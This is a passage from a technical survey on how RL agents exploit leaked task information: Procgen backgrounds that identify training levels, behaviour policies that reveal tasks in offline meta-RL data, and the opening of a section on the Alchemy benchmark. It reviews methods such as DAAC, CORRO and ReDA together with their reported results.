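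## Procgen: backgrounds that reveal how long a level is

In Sonic, agents could use the scoreboard instead of looking at the level. In Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games, agents can use the scenery to identify their training level. The scenery mainly helps them predict their reward, but this can also affect how they act.

Procgen generates each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the starting positions of objects and the visual design. In the easy setting, an agent trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps. It then plays levels drawn from the full range of seeds, without further learning. Scenery that identifies a training level leaks the task's identity.

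### Two openings in Ninja

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of Ninja, a platform game in which the goal is always to the right. The opening screens are equivalent in everything that matters for play, such as the positions of the player, the bombs and the platform, but one level has a black background and the other a blue one. A trained PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue level in 50.

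Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward n steps away is worth 10 × 0.999ⁿ now:

$$V_{\text{black}} = 10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76, \qquad V_{\text{blue}} = 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

V, the value of the opening screen, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The screen shows only the start of the level, so the agent can't see how far away the goal is. If it ignores the background and both levels are equally common, its best prediction is the average, 9.64, which is wrong by about 0.13 each time. If it learns that a black background means a short level and a blue background means a long one, it can predict both values exactly.

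### How the background reaches the policy

PPO trains two outputs at once, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the value of the current observation. The algorithm compares the rewards that followed an action with the critic's prediction, and makes the action more likely if they were higher. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

The actor and critic often share most of their network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that sharing saves computation but creates interference, because the two may need different features. In Ninja, the actor needs the positions of the bombs and platforms, and the critic's estimates also improve with information about the level's length. Training changes the shared layers to reduce the critic's error, so they come to represent the background, which reveals that length, and the actor receives those features too. Raileanu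 and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry.

A level's length shouldn't affect the first move in Ninja, since moving right is best in both levels. The harm is indirect, because once the features represent the background, the actor can learn responses that work only in the training levels with that background.

Length alone seems a weak reason for the critic to learn the background. Ignoring the background adds only about 0.016 to the critic's mean squared error in the two-level example. Whether the agent reaches the goal affects the return far more, because the reward is either 10 or 0. PPO averaged 7.3 points on Ninja's training levels, so it failed in about 27% of episodes. If it fails mostly in particular levels, learning which levels are hard reduces the critic's error much more than learning which are long. Raileanu and Fergus mention difficulty as well as length,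 although their example involves only length. Either would encourage the network to identify the level.

### Evidence that agents memorize level length

The PPO agent in the example predicted a higher value for the opening of the black level than for the opening of the blue one. Raileanu and Fergus also plotted PPO agents' predictions over a whole Ninja level. The true value rises almost in a straight line as the agent approaches the goal, by about 0.01 per step, because each step removes one discount factor of 0.999. The predictions of an agent trained on 200 levels also formed a nearly straight line, but those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. This suggests that the screen offers no general cue to the remaining distance and that the agent trained on 200 levels had memorized it. Raileanu and Fergus found the same contrast in single levels of CoinRun, Climber and Jumper.

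They also measured how much the predicted value of the opening screen varied across 200 training levels. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, it generally varied less for agents trained on more levels, as one would expect if agents trained on few levels memorize a separate value for each. But this doesn't show that the memorized values follow length rather than difficulty. A correlation between predicted initial value and episode length across all 200 levels would be more direct evidence than curves from single levels.

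Raileanu and Fergus then trained agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels but had a larger value error at the end of training. This fits their account, but the number of levels could have caused both changes, so the correlation can't show that accurate value prediction harms the policy.

### Keeping level length out of the policy

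The obvious remedy is to give the actor and critic separate networks. Raileanu and Fergus report that this had failed in earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, with no sign of progress in many games. They explain that the actor's own training signal is sparse and noisy, so it relies on the critic's signal to learn useful features. Their algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), replaces that signal with a different prediction task:

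1. The current policy plays and records observations, actions and rewards.
2. A separate value network learns to predict the discounted reward that followed each observation.
3. The algorithm uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do.
4. The policy network trains on the usual PPO objective and also learns to predict the advantage. The value network's error never changes the policy network's weights.

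The advantage depends much less on the length of the level. Suppose the agent wastes one step at the start of a Ninja level and then plays as before. It reaches the goal one step later, so the advantage of waiting is

$$10 \times 0.999^{\,n+1} - 10 \times 0.999^{\,n} = -0.001\,V.$$

The advantage is −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one. The values differ by 0.25, but the advantages differ by only 0.00025, so telling the levels apart would barely help the network predict the advantage. Raileanu and Fergus likewise found that the agent's estimated advantages for doing nothing were very similar in the two levels. They acknowledge that they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage improves generalization.

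Their second algorithm, Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC), adds an adversary. It takes two observations from the same episode and passes both through the policy network's encoder, the part that turns an image into features. A second network, the discriminator, sees only the features and guesses which observation came first. The discriminator trains to guess correctly, while the encoder trains to keep its output D, the probability that the first observation in the pair came earlier, close to one half. The encoder's loss is

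$$L_E = -\tfrac12 \log D - \tfrac12 \log (1-D),$$

which is smallest at D = ½. If the features reveal nothing about the order of observations, they can't reveal how many steps remain within an episode.

But the encoder's features can still identify the level. A feature that encodes a black background has the same value throughout a level with that background, so it doesn't help the discriminator, and the encoder isn't trained to remove it. Raileanu and Fergus point out that the background can vary within a level, and adversarial training discourages features that track those changes. This training targets progress through a level more directly than the level's identity.

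They compared the algorithms over ten training runs. The scores below are percentages of PPO's score, with training and test levels normalized separately, so a method's two scores can't be subtracted to find its generalization gap:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC (alters the images during training) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG (trains the policy network on values in separate phases) | 144.5 | 152.2 |
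| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC and IDAAC did best on new levels, although PPG did better in training. IDAAC's adversary added only 1.4 points on new levels, while the standard deviation between runs was about 6, so most or all of the improvement came from DAAC.

Two ablations help explain that improvement. One kept the separate value network but made the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network to predict both values and advantages. DAAC beat both ablations on most games, in training and on new levels. Neither a more accurate critic nor an added advantage prediction was enough to match DAAC, which is good evidence that value gradients can harm the policy network.

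The scores for individual games are less consistent with the account. In BigFish, IDAAC raised the score on new levels from 3.7 to 18.5 and reduced the gap between training and new levels from 5.5 to 3.3. In Ninja, the game that illustrates the problem, it raised the score on new levels from 5.9 to 6.8, but the training score rose further, from 7.3 to 8.9, so the gap grew from 1.4 to 2.1. Ninja therefore provides weak evidence that IDAAC solves the problem. In Maze, the gap shrank from 3.6 to 0.8 only because the training score fell.

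Raileanu and Fergus also tested the effect of the background directly by redrawing 1,000 observations from training levels of Ninja, Jumper and Climber, each with ten other backgrounds. Overall, the features and predictions of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG trained on the same number of levels. The change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods. They consider this result inconclusive because several buttons can have the same effect, so two policies can assign different probabilities to the buttons and still play alike. Grouping equivalent buttons before comparing the policies would fix this. Without that comparison, the evidence that background-sensitive features lead to background-sensitive actions comes mainly from the scores.

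### Measuring what the features reveal

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, later measured how well a network's features identify the training level. They trained PPO on Procgen, then fitted a linear classifier to the last layer shared by the actor and critic to predict which of 200 levels a single observation came from. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 92% in Miner, 34% in Ninja and 12% in Leaper. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), an earlier account of this work, calls the result surprising because the classifier used only one observation.

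Such a classifier estimates the mutual information I between the level and the features. Garcin and colleagues use a result by Bertrán and colleagues (2020), which implies that the generalization gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I},$$

where |L| is the number of training levels and no value exceeds D/2 in size. In Ninja, values lie between 0 and 10, so D = 20, and the estimated information is 2.62 nats (about 3.8 bits). The formula then gives a maximum gap of about 3.2 points, against a measured gap of 1.5. Unlike the bound for pose prediction, this one is small enough to be informative. It isn't a strict guarantee here, because a linear classifier can miss information that the features contain.

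Across games and training methods, the estimated information had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalization gap. This supports the idea that networks which identify their training levels generalize worse. But less information doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. Garcin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which training levels to play next, with all scores relative to the test score under uniform sampling:

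| Levels chosen | Classifier accuracy | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 49% | 153 | 100 |
| More often if the critic's error is high | 35% | 170 | 130 |
| More often if the features don't identify the level | 19% | 113 | 97 |

The last method had the smallest generalization gap but also the lowest score on new levels, because the agent learned less overall. The bound limits only the gap, and an agent that learned nothing would have a gap of zero.

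The method based on the critic's error gives some support to Raileanu and Fergus's explanation. A network that predicts a separate value for every level has to identify the level, so avoiding levels with low error means avoiding those the network has begun to memorize. But the correlation between level information and value error across all the experiments was only −0.18. The negative sign fits the explanation, but the critic's accuracy accounts for little of the variation in level information.

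Level information is also a poor measure of the leak when the agent needs to see the level. In Maze, the agent sees the whole layout and uses it to find its way. The classifier's accuracy was about 65%, and sampling levels by the critic's error didn't reduce it. That accuracy could come from the layout or from an irrelevant background, and the measure doesn't distinguish them.

### What separate networks change

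Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the asymmetry more directly. They estimated how much information the observations contained about the level, and what share of it the features kept. They did this for PPO, PPG and DCPG, a variant of PPG that trains on delayed value targets:

| Share of level information kept | Shared network | Separate actor | Separate critic |
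|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| PPG | 70.0% | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| DCPG | 77.6% | 76.4% | 81.7% |

In PPO, the separate critic keeps more level information than a shared network and the separate actor keeps less, as Raileanu and Fergus's account predicts. But the shared network made three passes over each batch of data, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine. Garcin and colleagues found that extra updates were the main cause of increased level information in PPG, so the number of passes could explain some of the difference in PPO. Using the same number for all three networks would show whether it does.

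PPG doesn't fit the simplest version of the account, because separating its networks *increased* the actor's level information, yet PPG still performs much better than PPO. PPG trains the actor's network to predict values, but it uses batches collected over many rounds of play. Garcin and colleagues found that performance improved only when these batches were large and diverse. They conclude that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, including value information. Value prediction seems to be harmful when it leads the network to learn facts about particular levels.

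They also found that separate networks improved PPO's training and test scores without an advantage target, and that adding one made no noticeable difference. This conflicts with the earlier report that separating the networks fails on its own. Their version used the same numbers of passes as DAAC, which may partly explain the conflict. In DAAC's ablations, predicting the advantage worked better than predicting the value. Both results can hold if the advantage target is useful mainly as a harmless replacement for the value target, and a well-tuned actor needs neither.

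An actor can generalize while keeping some information about the level. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Even if its features contained only the correct decision, a "reject" would still be evidence about the level if some levels have more defective parts than others. Removing that information would make the agent worse, because it comes from deciding correctly.

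### Why the leak lowers test scores

In BigFish, some training levels have distinctive backgrounds. Garcin and colleagues explain that an agent can use such a background to identify the level and anticipate when and where fish will appear. This helps both the actor and the critic during training. But backgrounds and fish positions are unrelated across levels, so in a new level the agent may prepare for fish that don't appear.

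The leak therefore exists only in training, like the random wall patterns in the two-door game. In new levels, an agent that has learned to rely on backgrounds does worse than one that ignores them. When Garcin and colleagues sampled BigFish levels by the critic's error, the classifier's accuracy fell from 67% to 17% and the score on new levels rose from 4.2 to 11.5. The sampling method may have helped in other ways, but these changes are what one would expect if the leak hurts generalization.

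Memorized backgrounds therefore can't easily explain a high Procgen test score, though this depends on how the generator assigns backgrounds. If it always gave short levels black backgrounds and long levels blue ones, the background would reveal a new level's length too.

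## Logged data: when the collecting policy gives the task away

In logged data, the behaviour of the recorded agent can identify the task, just as the background can identify a training level in Procgen. Offline meta-RL trains an agent only on logged data, which suits fields such as robotics and healthcare, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Each training task comes with a dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that collected the data, called the behaviour policy, is usually a standard RL agent trained on that task alone.

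A context encoder turns a sample of transitions, called the context, into a task representation z. The agent's policy chooses actions from the current state and z. In training, the context comes from the task's dataset. In a new task, a different kind of policy may have to collect the context, and researchers call the resulting mismatch context shift.

The probability of a context c in task w is

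$$p(c \mid w) = p(s_1)\prod_j \pi_w(a_j \mid s_j)\; R(r_j \mid s_j, a_j, w)\; P(s_{j+1} \mid s_j, a_j, w),$$

where π_w is the behaviour policy for that task. The action probabilities no longer cancel out of the belief, because π_w differs between tasks. The recorded actions, and the states they lead to, are therefore evidence about w even if the encoder ignores every reward.

### Two cheetahs

Suppose two HalfCheetahs have learned to run at their target speeds, one at 1 m/s and the other at 3 m/s. Ignoring the effort penalty, the reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the cheetah's speed and its target. The last row of the table shows a recording of a cheetah running at 3 m/s, with rewards computed for a target of 1 m/s.

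| Recording | Speed | Reward per step | True target | Target according to speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training task B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| New recording | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The training recordings have the same reward, so speed is the easiest way to tell them apart. An encoder that has learned to use only speed treats the new recording as a 3 m/s task. The agent then runs at 3 m/s and loses 2 points at every step. The reward was enough to identify the correct target, since an error of 2 m/s at a speed of 3 m/s means that the target is 1 or 5 m/s, and 5 is impossible if targets only go up to 3.

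Li, Vuong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning*, warned early on that a task-inference network can ignore rewards in this way. FOCAL, a widely used method that Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, introduced, shows why ordinary training doesn't prevent it. FOCAL compares the representations of two contexts and uses the loss

$$\begin{cases} \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 & \text{if both come from the same dataset,}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta}{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^{n} + \epsilon} & \text{if they come from different datasets.}\end{cases}$$

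The loss pulls contexts from the same dataset together and pushes contexts from different datasets apart. An encoder that reads only speed can achieve a low loss, because the loss depends on which dataset a context came from, not on how the encoder recognized that dataset.

Li, Yang and Luo assume that any single transition is enough to identify its task, because no two tasks produce the same reward and next state from the same state and action. The velocity task breaks this assumption at 2 m/s, where targets of 1 and 3 m/s both give a reward of −1. Even where the assumption holds, the encoder may not use the task information that the transitions contain.

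### Swapping the recordings

Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, tested for this directly. They trained one standard agent on each of 20 training tasks and 20 test tasks, saved copies of each agent as it learned, and kept all its experience. They trained the meta-agents on the data from the 20 training tasks, then gave them two kinds of context in each test task. A matched context was a trajectory from the agent trained on that test task. For a swapped context, they took a saved agent from an arbitrary task and ran it in the test task, so the context had the test task's rewards and dynamics but behaviour learned on another task.

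The CORRO paper compares its method with FOCAL and with Offline PEARL, a version of PEARL for logged data that has no separate loss for its encoder. It also tests an encoder trained to predict the true task parameters, which a meta-RL agent wouldn't normally have. Half-Cheetah-Vel varies the target velocity, Ant-Dir varies the direction of travel, Point-Robot varies a goal on a plane, and the last two environments vary the body's physics.

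| Return, matched → swapped | Offline PEARL | FOCAL | CORRO | Encoder given true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | −31.2 → −242.7 | −38.0 → −204.1 | −33.7 → −89.7 | −31.6 → −32.1 |
| Ant-Dir | 155.4 → 141.5 | 109.8 → 53.5 | 156.8 → 154.7 | 136.0 → 131.7 |
| Point-Robot | −5.4 → −6.7 | −6.1 → −7.3 | −5.2 → −6.4 | −4.9 → −5.8 |
| Walker-Param | 259.1 → 254.7 | 225.4 → 193.3 | 301.5 → 284.0 | 232.7 → 221.2 |
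| Hopper-Param | 244.0 → 236.6 | 195.6 → 199.7 | 267.6 → 268.0 | 269.2 → 251.9 |

FOCAL and Offline PEARL nearly failed on Half-Cheetah-Vel. Suppose targets are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and an episode lasts 200 steps, as in PEARL's original experiments. An agent that ignored the context and always ran at 1.5 would miss the target by 0.75 on average and lose 150 points. Adding the roughly 30 points that even the best agents lose gives a score of about −180. Both methods scored below that, so the swapped context was probably worse for them than no context. An agent that ran at the speed of an unrelated expert would score about −230, which is similar to their results.

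Scores fell much less in the other environments. In the two with varying physics, most of the changes were within the spread between training runs. On Point-Robot, where a perfect policy scores about −5 and a random one about −9, every method lost around one point, and CORRO lost almost as much as FOCAL.

Yuan and Lu also collected contexts with a policy that acts at random. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, Offline PEARL then scored −35.4 and FOCAL −41.6, close to their matched scores, so an unfamiliar collecting policy isn't enough to cause the failure. This is probably because every training dataset includes its agent's early, unskilled behaviour, which looks similar across tasks, so the encoders had to learn to use the reward for that kind of behaviour. They fail when the behaviour looks like that of another task's expert.

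### Data that can't separate task from policy

The encoder trained on true parameters lost almost no performance on Half-Cheetah-Vel. If speed had been the only usable pattern in the data, this encoder should have failed too, so the logs probably contained enough information to learn the right rule, though some datasets don't.

*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) calls this problem MDP ambiguity. In its example, one recording shows an agent walking to a blue circle and receiving a reward, and another shows an agent doing the same with a yellow circle. The recordings could come from two tasks with one rewarding circle each, or from a single task in which both circles give a reward and two policies prefer different circles. Both explanations fit the recordings equally well, and even an infinite number of similar recordings wouldn't distinguish them.

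Data from several tasks are ambiguous if one MDP, combined with two different policies, could have produced the data of two of the tasks. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the data are unambiguous if, for every pair of tasks, some state-action pair occurs in both datasets and has a different reward or outcome in each. For example, if the agent heading for the blue circle had sometimes visited the yellow one and received no reward, a single task could not explain both datasets.

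Whether the cheetah logs satisfy the condition can depend on whether they include the acceleration. A cheetah with a target of 3 m/s passes through 1 m/s while accelerating and gets a reward of −2 there, whereas the cheetah with a target of 1 m/s gets 0 at that speed. If their postures and actions overlap too, the full logs satisfy the condition. If the logs kept only the steady running, the two datasets would share no speeds, and a single task that rewards both 1 and 3 m/s would explain both.

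Anyone who knew that the reward always peaks at a single target speed could rule out that explanation. Ambiguity therefore depends on the learner's set of possible tasks, and Dorfman and colleagues don't want to restrict a neural network to a particular set.

They propose two remedies. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, the designer can relabel the data. Their method, BOReL, replaces the rewards in one task's trajectory with those of a randomly chosen task, as *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. Relabelling task B's recording with task A's rewards produces the last row of the cheetah table, so speed alone no longer predicts the target. If the dynamics differ, changing the rewards isn't enough, and the designer has to run the same policies in different tasks when collecting the data.

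Both remedies require something a fixed log may not provide, either the true reward functions or renewed access to the environments. BOReL's velocity experiment also used a large dataset, 400 million transitions according to *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (2021). That paper used 240 thousand transitions, found that BOReL performed relatively poorly, and suggests that the smaller, lower-quality dataset may be the reason.

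### Comparing transitions that share a state and action

CORRO tries to get the benefit of relabelling without the true reward functions. Its encoder represents each transition separately, and a second network takes a weighted average of the results to produce z. The encoder learns by contrastive learning, which rewards it for giving similar representations to some pairs of inputs and different ones to others:

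1. Take two transitions, x and x′, from the same task.
2. Keep the state and action of x, but replace the reward and next state with ones that another task might have produced. The result is a negative example, x*.
3. Train the encoder so that x is more similar to x′ than to any of the negatives.

If z, z′ and z* are the representations of the three and S measures similarity, the encoder maximizes

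$$\log \frac{e^{S(z,z')}}{e^{S(z,z')} + \sum e^{S(z,z^*)}}.$$

Suppose transition x comes from task B and has a speed of 3 and a reward of 0. The other transition x′ might have a speed of 2.5 and a reward of −0.5, while a negative might have a speed of 3 and a reward of −2. An encoder that uses only speed gives x and the negative identical representations, the worst possible result for a negative. An encoder that infers the target speed matches x with x′ instead.

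The difficulty is generating the negatives. Yuan and Lu tried a generative model that trains on all the datasets together and proposes plausible outcomes for a given state and action. They also tried simply adding random noise to the reward, which works only if the tasks differ in their rewards. Their comparison on Half-Cheetah-Vel shows how much each part of the method contributes:

| How the encoder trains | Matched | Swapped |
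|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories, FOCAL's loss | −38.0 | −204.1 |
| Whole trajectories, contrastive loss | −41.9 | −208.2 |
| Single transitions, negatives taken directly from other datasets | −34.1 | −97.6 |
| Single transitions, negatives from the generative model | −33.7 | −89.7 |
| Single transitions, negatives from reward noise | −34.3 | −84.5 |
| Single transitions, negatives from a separate model of each task | −40.8 | −245.3 |

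Encoding single transitions brought most of the improvement, and the generated negatives added only 8 to 13 points. A single transition also shows the cheetah's speed, but the logs include acceleration and early training, so a transition at 2 m/s could come from many tasks. A long stretch of running shows the speed the agent settled at.

Poor negatives can also make results worse. A separate model for each task must extrapolate to speeds its dataset hardly covers, and on swapped contexts that version did as badly as Offline PEARL. The shared generative model failed on Point-Robot, scoring −9.4 even with matched contexts, about as bad as acting at random. The behaviour policies there head in different directions and rarely visit the same places, so the model reproduces the outcome from the one task whose data covers each place. This failure is closely related to ambiguity, because the tasks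 share too few states and actions to compare.

### Penalizing information about the policy

Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the behaviour policy from z directly. They start from the mutual information between the two:

$$I(z;\pi_\beta) = H(\pi_\beta) - H(\pi_\beta \mid z).$$

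The encoder can't change H(π_β), because the data are fixed. Lowering the mutual information therefore means raising H(π_β | z), the uncertainty about the behaviour policy that remains once z is known. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, so their method, ER-TRL, estimates it:

1. A generator network receives a state, z and random noise, and produces an action.
2. A discriminator network tries to tell these actions from the recorded ones, which trains the generator to imitate the behaviour policies.
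3. The method computes the covariance matrix Σ of the generated actions and treats them as normally distributed, so their entropy is ½ log det Σ plus a constant.
4. The encoder trains to increase this entropy while also minimizing FOCAL's loss.

The generator can produce a narrow range of actions if z identifies which expert made the recording, but its actions have to vary more if z reveals little about the expert.

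The two parts of the training objective conflict. When each task has only one behaviour policy, a z that identifies the task also identifies the policy, so the mutual information between z and the policy can't be zero. The encoder should make z independent of the policy *given the task*, so that a slow cheetah and a fast one scored against the same target get the same z. ER-TRL's penalty only approximates this, and too strong a penalty would also remove information about the task from z.

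Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues compared the agent's performance with contexts from the behaviour policy and with contexts it collected itself, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100. The agent's own contexts can mislead it in a different way, because it starts by acting on a default z. If that z makes it run at 3 m/s, an encoder that uses only speed will infer a target of 3 m/s, whatever the true target is.

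On Ant-Dir, with test tasks from the same range as in training, ER-TRL's score fell from 69.1 to 53.6 and FOCAL's from 60.8 to 42.4. ER-TRL scored higher with both kinds of context, but its drop was only slightly smaller. The drops differed more with directions outside the training range, where ER-TRL fell from 54.9 to 27.6 and FOCAL from 47.8 to 4.0.

They also measured how much the expert policies differed between tasks in each environment. The entropy term tended to help more where the experts differed more, with a correlation of 0.75 for tasks inside the training range and 0.69 for tasks outside it. One would expect this if behaviour is the source of the leak, but with so few environments, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level.

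### Training on contexts that confuse the encoder

The skill of the agent that collected the data can also mislead a task encoder. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, using a balancing pendulum with two strengths of gravity. The normal-gravity recordings came from an agent with an average return of 100, and the double-gravity recordings from one with a return of 50. The researchers then tested encoders on normal-gravity recordings from a weaker agent, whose return was also 50. FOCAL's representations of these recordings were not reliably close to those of normal gravity, and the agent relying on them performed poorly.

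Jia and colleagues' method, ReDA, generates harder training contexts for the encoder. It learns several models of each task's dynamics from the logs. An adversarial policy acts in these simulated tasks and is trained to produce contexts that the encoder can't tell apart, while the encoder is trained to tell them apart. Because the same policy acts in every simulated task, its behavior can't identify the task. To discourage the policy from reaching situations where the models are wrong, ReDA penalizes uncertain predictions and includes some of the ordinary task reward in the policy's objective. ReDA handles only tasks that differ in their dynamics. Jia and colleagues leave differences in reward to relabelling, so ReDA doesn't address the cheetah example.

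They tested it on 21 sets of tasks with varying gravity or joint damping. The average scores were:

| | Agent's own context | Context from other policies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDA | 3,073 | 2,845 | 7% |
| Same offline RL algorithm without augmentation | 2,484 | 2,189 | 12% |
| FOCAL | 2,232 | 2,042 | 9% |
| CORRO | 2,315 | 1,822 | 21% |

ReDA did best by a wide margin, perhaps because it recognizes tasks better in general. Its percentage drop is close to FOCAL's, so a smaller gap between the two kinds of context doesn't explain most of its advantage. CORRO did worst with other policies' contexts here. Jia and colleagues collected data with only one, three or five saved agents per task, whereas Yuan and Lu used the whole training history, which gives an encoder much more variety to learn from.

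Augmentation sometimes helps even without the adversary. On the Walker body with varying gravity and data from one saved agent, the score was 834 without augmentation, 1,198 with a random policy in the simulated tasks, and 1,350 with the adversary. With data from five agents, the random policy lowered the score from 1,349 to 1,220, while the full method with the adversary raised it to 2,421.

### What had changed by 2026

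Recent methods rely more on prediction. An encoder that has to help predict rewards and next states can't succeed by recognizing the expert alone, at least when different experts have visited the same situations. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, build on a decomposition from UNICORN, an earlier method that predicts one step ahead. It splits a context X into the part the policy influences directly, X_b = (s, a), and the task's response, X_t = (r, s′):

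$$I(z;X) = I(z;X_t \mid X_b) + I(z;X_b).$$

A good encoder should increase the first term on the right, the information about how the task responds to a given state and action, and keep down the second, which includes the expert's habits. Qian and colleagues' method, MetaSTAR, trains a transformer to predict how a compressed version of the state and reward will develop, and it derives z from the same network. They compared returns with logged contexts and with contexts that the agent collected itself:

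| Return, logged → own context | FOCAL | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 194 → 115 | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
| Walker-Param | 116 → 84 | 103 → 117 | 140 → 139 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −36 → −57 | −32 → −56 | −33 → −60 |
| Point-Robot-Sparse | 28 → 5 | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |

MetaSTAR nearly closed the gap on Ant-Dir and Walker-Param, but on Cheetah-Vel it did no better than the older methods. In the navigation task with sparse rewards, it lost half its return, though it still scored far above the others. These are averages over only three training runs. FOCAL's −57 on Cheetah-Vel can't be compared with the −204 that Yuan and Lu reported, because an agent's own exploration is less misleading than a recording of the wrong expert. The results therefore don't establish how MetaSTAR would do in the swap test.

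Qian and colleagues also prove that if a prediction loss is at most ε, changing the behaviour policy changes the distribution of z by at most √(2ε) in total variation distance. But their training stops reducing this loss once it reaches 1, where the bound is about 1.4. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that loss. Their plots show z clustering by task, but if each task's data came from a different agent, clustering by behaviour policy would look the same.

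In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026) train the encoder to help predict a learned, compressed state several steps ahead. They argue that contrastive learning teaches an encoder to separate tasks without making it represent what differs between them. Combining contrastive learning with this prediction gave better results on new tasks than earlier methods. They also divided their predictive model's error into the parts that came from compressing the state, predicting its dynamics, and using z in place of the true task identity. The error from using z was the largest in most experiments, even though they measured it on the same transitions used for training, with no change of collecting policy.

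### When the expert's behaviour is a fair clue

Inferring the task from behaviour is sometimes correct. If the test context also comes from an expert in that task, an ideal Bayesian agent would use π_w when computing its belief. Someone who watches a skilled warehouse worker carry a box to a shelf learns where the box goes without seeing any reward. FOCAL assumes that logged data are available for the test tasks too, and under that assumption the cue still works at test time. On matched Half-Cheetah-Vel contexts, Offline PEARL had the best average return.

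Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because it requires access to the test tasks in advance. Also, someone who has already trained an expert policy for the new task could usually just deploy it instead of using it to collect data. This objection is weaker for human demonstrations, since a person may be willing to show a robot a job once but not to do it every day. In that case the designer means the robot to learn from the demonstrator's behaviour, so the task information in that behaviour isn't a leak.

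Even then, an encoder that can use only behaviour is fragile, because the next demonstrator may be less skilled or doing something else. Robustness needn't reduce performance much, since the encoder trained on true parameters scored within half a point of Offline PEARL on matched Half-Cheetah-Vel contexts.

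## Alchemy and POPGym Arcade: revealing the hidden state on purpose

In the logged-data experiments, an encoder trained on the true task parameters showed how much information the logs contained. Researchers have made similar comparisons with two benchmarks by giving agents the hidden information and measuring how their scores change. The hidden information in Alchemy is a set of rules that differs between tasks, while in POPGym Arcade it is mostly something the agent has already seen and has to remember.

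### The hidden chemistry

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a 3D video game of the same name, built at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The player stands at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, along with its value. A light on each stone shows its current value, which is −3, −1, +1 or +15. The player collects that value by dropping the stone into the cauldron.

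In Alchemy, the hidden task parameter is the chemistry, which determines what each potion does and which stones are valuable. It stays the same for a trial of ten one-minute episodes, then changes for the next trial. (Wang and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) The stones, the potions, their positions and the lighting change every episode.

Each stone has three hidden coordinates, each −1 or 1, so it sits at one of the eight corners of a cube. Its value is the sum of the coordinates, except that the best corner, (1, 1, 1), is worth 15 instead of 3. A potion changes one coordinate in one direction. Potion colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so if green changes the first coordinate from −1 to 1, red changes it back. In some chemistries, certain potions work only on stones in certain states.

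There are 48 ways to assign the potion colours to coordinates and directions, 32 ways to match the coordinates to a stone's appearance, and 109 patterns of which changes are possible:

$$48 \times 32 \times 109 = 167{,}424 \text{ chemistries.}$$

A good player experiments and then reuses what it has learned. Suppose a stone worth −1 is worth +1 after a dip in the green potion. The player now knows that green raises one coordinate and what that change looks like. It also knows, without trying red, that red reverses the change. If nothing happens, either the coordinate was already 1 or green doesn't work on stones in that state, and the player can find out which by trying a different stone.

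The first observation contains some information about the chemistry, because the lights show how valuable each visible stone is. The designers display this on purpose, so it isn't a leak. But the agent has to try the potions to discover their effects.

### What knowing the chemistry is worth

Wang and colleagues wrote three reference players. The random heuristic picks a stone and dips it into random potions until it is worth 15, then moves on to another stone. It needs no memory, because the light shows when to stop. The ideal observer tracks every chemistry that fits what it has seen and searches all possible actions for those that maximize its expected score in the current episode. The oracle does a similar search but knows the chemistry from the start.

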